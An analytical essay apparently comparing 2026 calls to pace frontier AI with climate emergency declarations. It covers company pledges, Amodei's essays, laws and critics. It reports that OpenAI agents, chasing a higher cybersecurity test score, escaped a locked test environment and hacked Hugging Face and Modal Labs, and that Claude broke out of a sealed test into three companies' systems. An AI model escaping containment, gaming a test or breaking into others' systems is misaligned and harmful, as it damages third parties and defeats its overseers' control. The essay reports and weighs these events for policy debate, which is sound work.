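US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further than the campaigners by proposing a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. The ban in the campaigners' statement could end with a scientific breakthrough and public consent, but Congress would have to repeal a permanent law.

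### The break-ins as focusing events

When the red lines campaign began, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its organisers, said the goal was to act before a major incident happened (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). Ten months later, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed such an incident, in which its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

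In another case, Claude broke out of a supposedly sealed environment during one of Anthropic's tests and entered the systems of three real companies. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute has documented further unauthorised actions by models from both developers.

These incidents fit the definition of a focusing event in most respects. They were sudden and turned an abstract danger into a story with a date and named victims. But nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, so they could not move the public as a hurricane does. They were also easy to misunderstand. Two articles about the Hugging Face break-in do not make clear that one company's AI had attacked another company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* calls the break-in an "experiment", and Outlook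 India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* places it in a joint project between the two companies.

Some people already had a remedy prepared when OpenAI made its disclosure. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help develop the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

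That request is cautious because it rests only on the possibility that a threshold exists and that the tools would take time to build, so nobody needs to know where the threshold is. It also gives governments little to refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI endorsed the statement and added that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

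On 4 September the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked for more in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), which called on all frontier companies to "immediately" agree on a framework for pacing development. Three days later, Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wanted more, including common safety limits and independent verification.

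*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the warning with the shortest time limit. He wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face agents had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

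He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models safer.

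### What companies and governments did next

The companies acted first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. OpenAI later shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. After Amodei's essay, Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators.

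President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling the UN General Assembly in September that his country would refuse any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times interpreted Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

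Both governments nevertheless took small steps that month. Trump and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly about self-regulation. The United States also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, though it cannot prevent an incident.

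It is hard to say how much of this the break-ins caused, because Amodei's essay and a public resignation at Anthropic drew attention to the same issue within weeks. Several possible causes similarly overlapped before the wave of climate declarations. The break-ins are most clearly linked to OpenAI's pause, since Altman gave the breach as the reason.

According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. Many of them were worried about access or the power of a few companies, so the figure does not measure concern about losing control.

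### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. Amodei still considered a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

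Anthropic had already delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour, while smaller-scale research continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

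According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident prompted this six-week delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is small compared with the extra year or two he hoped for, since the company would need about nine such delays to gain one year.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models takes 90 days to build and needs the previous one's help, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by about 13 per cent. A wait of 60 to 90 days slows it by 40 to 50 per cent.

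A waiting period matters more if the loop speeds up. Any fixed wait rules out unbounded growth in a finite time, because each pass through the loop must take at least as long as the wait. But a two-week wait could still allow growth that people would experience as an explosion. If building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year. If each generation doubled the level of technology, that level would rise about 67-million-fold in a year. It would rise 64-fold with a 60-day wait and 16-fold with a 90-day wait.

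Both calculations assume that developers can do no useful work on the next model while they wait. In practice they could use older models, so the real effect would be smaller than calculated. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first step. The pause would also give human researchers time to study each new model before relying on it, which would be useful even if progress hardly slowed.

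Several critics think the proposals fall far short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so one country could not slow down for long enough alone. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

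The two men disagree mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. An American law could provide much of the time needed if the work takes a year or two, but only an international agreement could if it takes a decade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small. Neither essay settles how hard the work is, and a government that is unsure would have reason to start international talks early, since they take longer than passing a law.

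### Promises compared with declarations

City councils and parliaments declared climate emergencies, whereas many of the strongest AI warnings come from people who build the technology. This difference affects what their promises can achieve. A British council controls only a few per cent of the emissions in its area. Anthropic controls all of its own training, so delaying it directly affects what its chief executive is warning about, though it does not delay anyone else's training.

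| Measure | Who makes it | What it requires | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's climate declaration | Elected councillors | Usually a plan or report | The council, by a vote |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | The company | Holding back its own work | The company |
| White House accord | The president and executives | Voluntary steps | Any signatory, for itself |
| Waiting period in law, as Amodei proposes | Congress | 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer | Congress |

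A company can reverse its promises more easily than a council can. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development from its safety policy. Kent's councillors, by contrast, had to pass a motion to withdraw their climate declaration, so opponents could argue against the motion and residents could see who voted for it.

Outsiders also find it harder to check a company's promise. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the delayed training or will see the training begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait.

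Anthropic's disclosure to investors provides one indirect check. According to the same blogger, the document it filed on 26 October, before selling shares, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. He believes that the company really did delay something, because a false statement there could have legal consequences. Independent evaluators could provide a better check, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

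Laws would be harder to abandon. In England, climate commitments backed by national law survived better than council targets. Amodei wants federal AI law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would give some protection if a later Congress weakened the federal law.

### Warnings from people who sell the product

The most common objection is that AI companies profit from the fear. Warning that a product might escape human control implies that it is very powerful, and companies benefit when investors believe that. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, between Amodei's two essays, and one of the readings Alberto lists is that the earlier essay was marketing for the sale. Quartz had similarly said that an essay Amodei published in January read partly as a "positioning statement".

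The rise in the share price fits this suspicion but does not confirm it. The price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Tech Trenches reports that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused. Investors at least did not treat six weeks as a serious loss.

A second version of the objection is regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Amodei's five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small ones would be exempt. But he also writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the current ranking, in which Anthropic is near the top.

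O'Callahan, who signed the employees' statement, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agrees with it, and that the people he knows who signed it are sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because believing the warning would be disturbing.

His reply answers the charge of bad faith better than the charge of bias, because sincere people can still overestimate the importance of their own work. But a commercial motive does not make a claim false, and many who have signed such warnings have nothing to sell. The signatories of the red lines call include former heads of state, Nobel laureates in economics and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims. The break-ins also fit poorly with the theory that such warnings are marketing, since a company gains little from admitting that its product hacked another business.

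The accusation is stronger against particular measures than against the warnings as a whole. Readers can judge each measure by how much the company gives up and whether anyone else can check it. Anthropic probably gives up something by delaying, but outsiders cannot yet verify it. Admitting evaluators requires the company to give up less and makes later promises easier to check. Anthropic also released two new models ten days before its shares began trading. Continuing to sell new models is consistent with Amodei's request for a slower pace, but not with any claim that the danger requires a halt.

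### What the messages do, and what happens when a date passes

Critics have long worried that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as discrimination or false information. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people in all. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

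That finding is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which one fear pushes out another. It cannot show whether politicians, who have limited time, neglect present harms when they debate extinction. As with the climate experiments, reading a few headlines is different from years of exposure.

The false alarm effect depends on what people think a warning predicted. The 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning will end between March and September 2027. He wrote that a swarm of agents "could be capable" of seizing the internet, not that one would. If companies keep such agents contained, nothing visible will happen, even though the warning could have been right. Many listeners will probably remember it as a prediction of disaster within a year, just as many people thought the IPCC's "twelve years" meant the time left before a catastrophe.

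Forecasts with later dates make this confusion more likely. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of work) to arrive in 2050, if it arrives this century. That does not contradict Amodei, because a swarm of agents needs only to be good at hacking to cause great damage. But someone who hears both dates could easily conclude that one of the speakers is wrong by decades.

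People who warn about AI have also begun to discredit one another's earlier warnings. In his January essay, Amodei said that AI "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. In September he wrote that pausing AI had made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He may be right, but a sceptic can now quote the head of a leading AI company as saying that the last wave of alarm was exaggerated, and ask why this one is different.

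His best answer is the record of incidents, which in 2023 did not yet include agents that had broken out of a test and attacked other companies. Unlike scientists who warn about ice sheets, AI researchers can sometimes check a warning against events within months. That makes false alarms easier to expose, but it also means a sound warning can gain credibility before the worst harm occurs.
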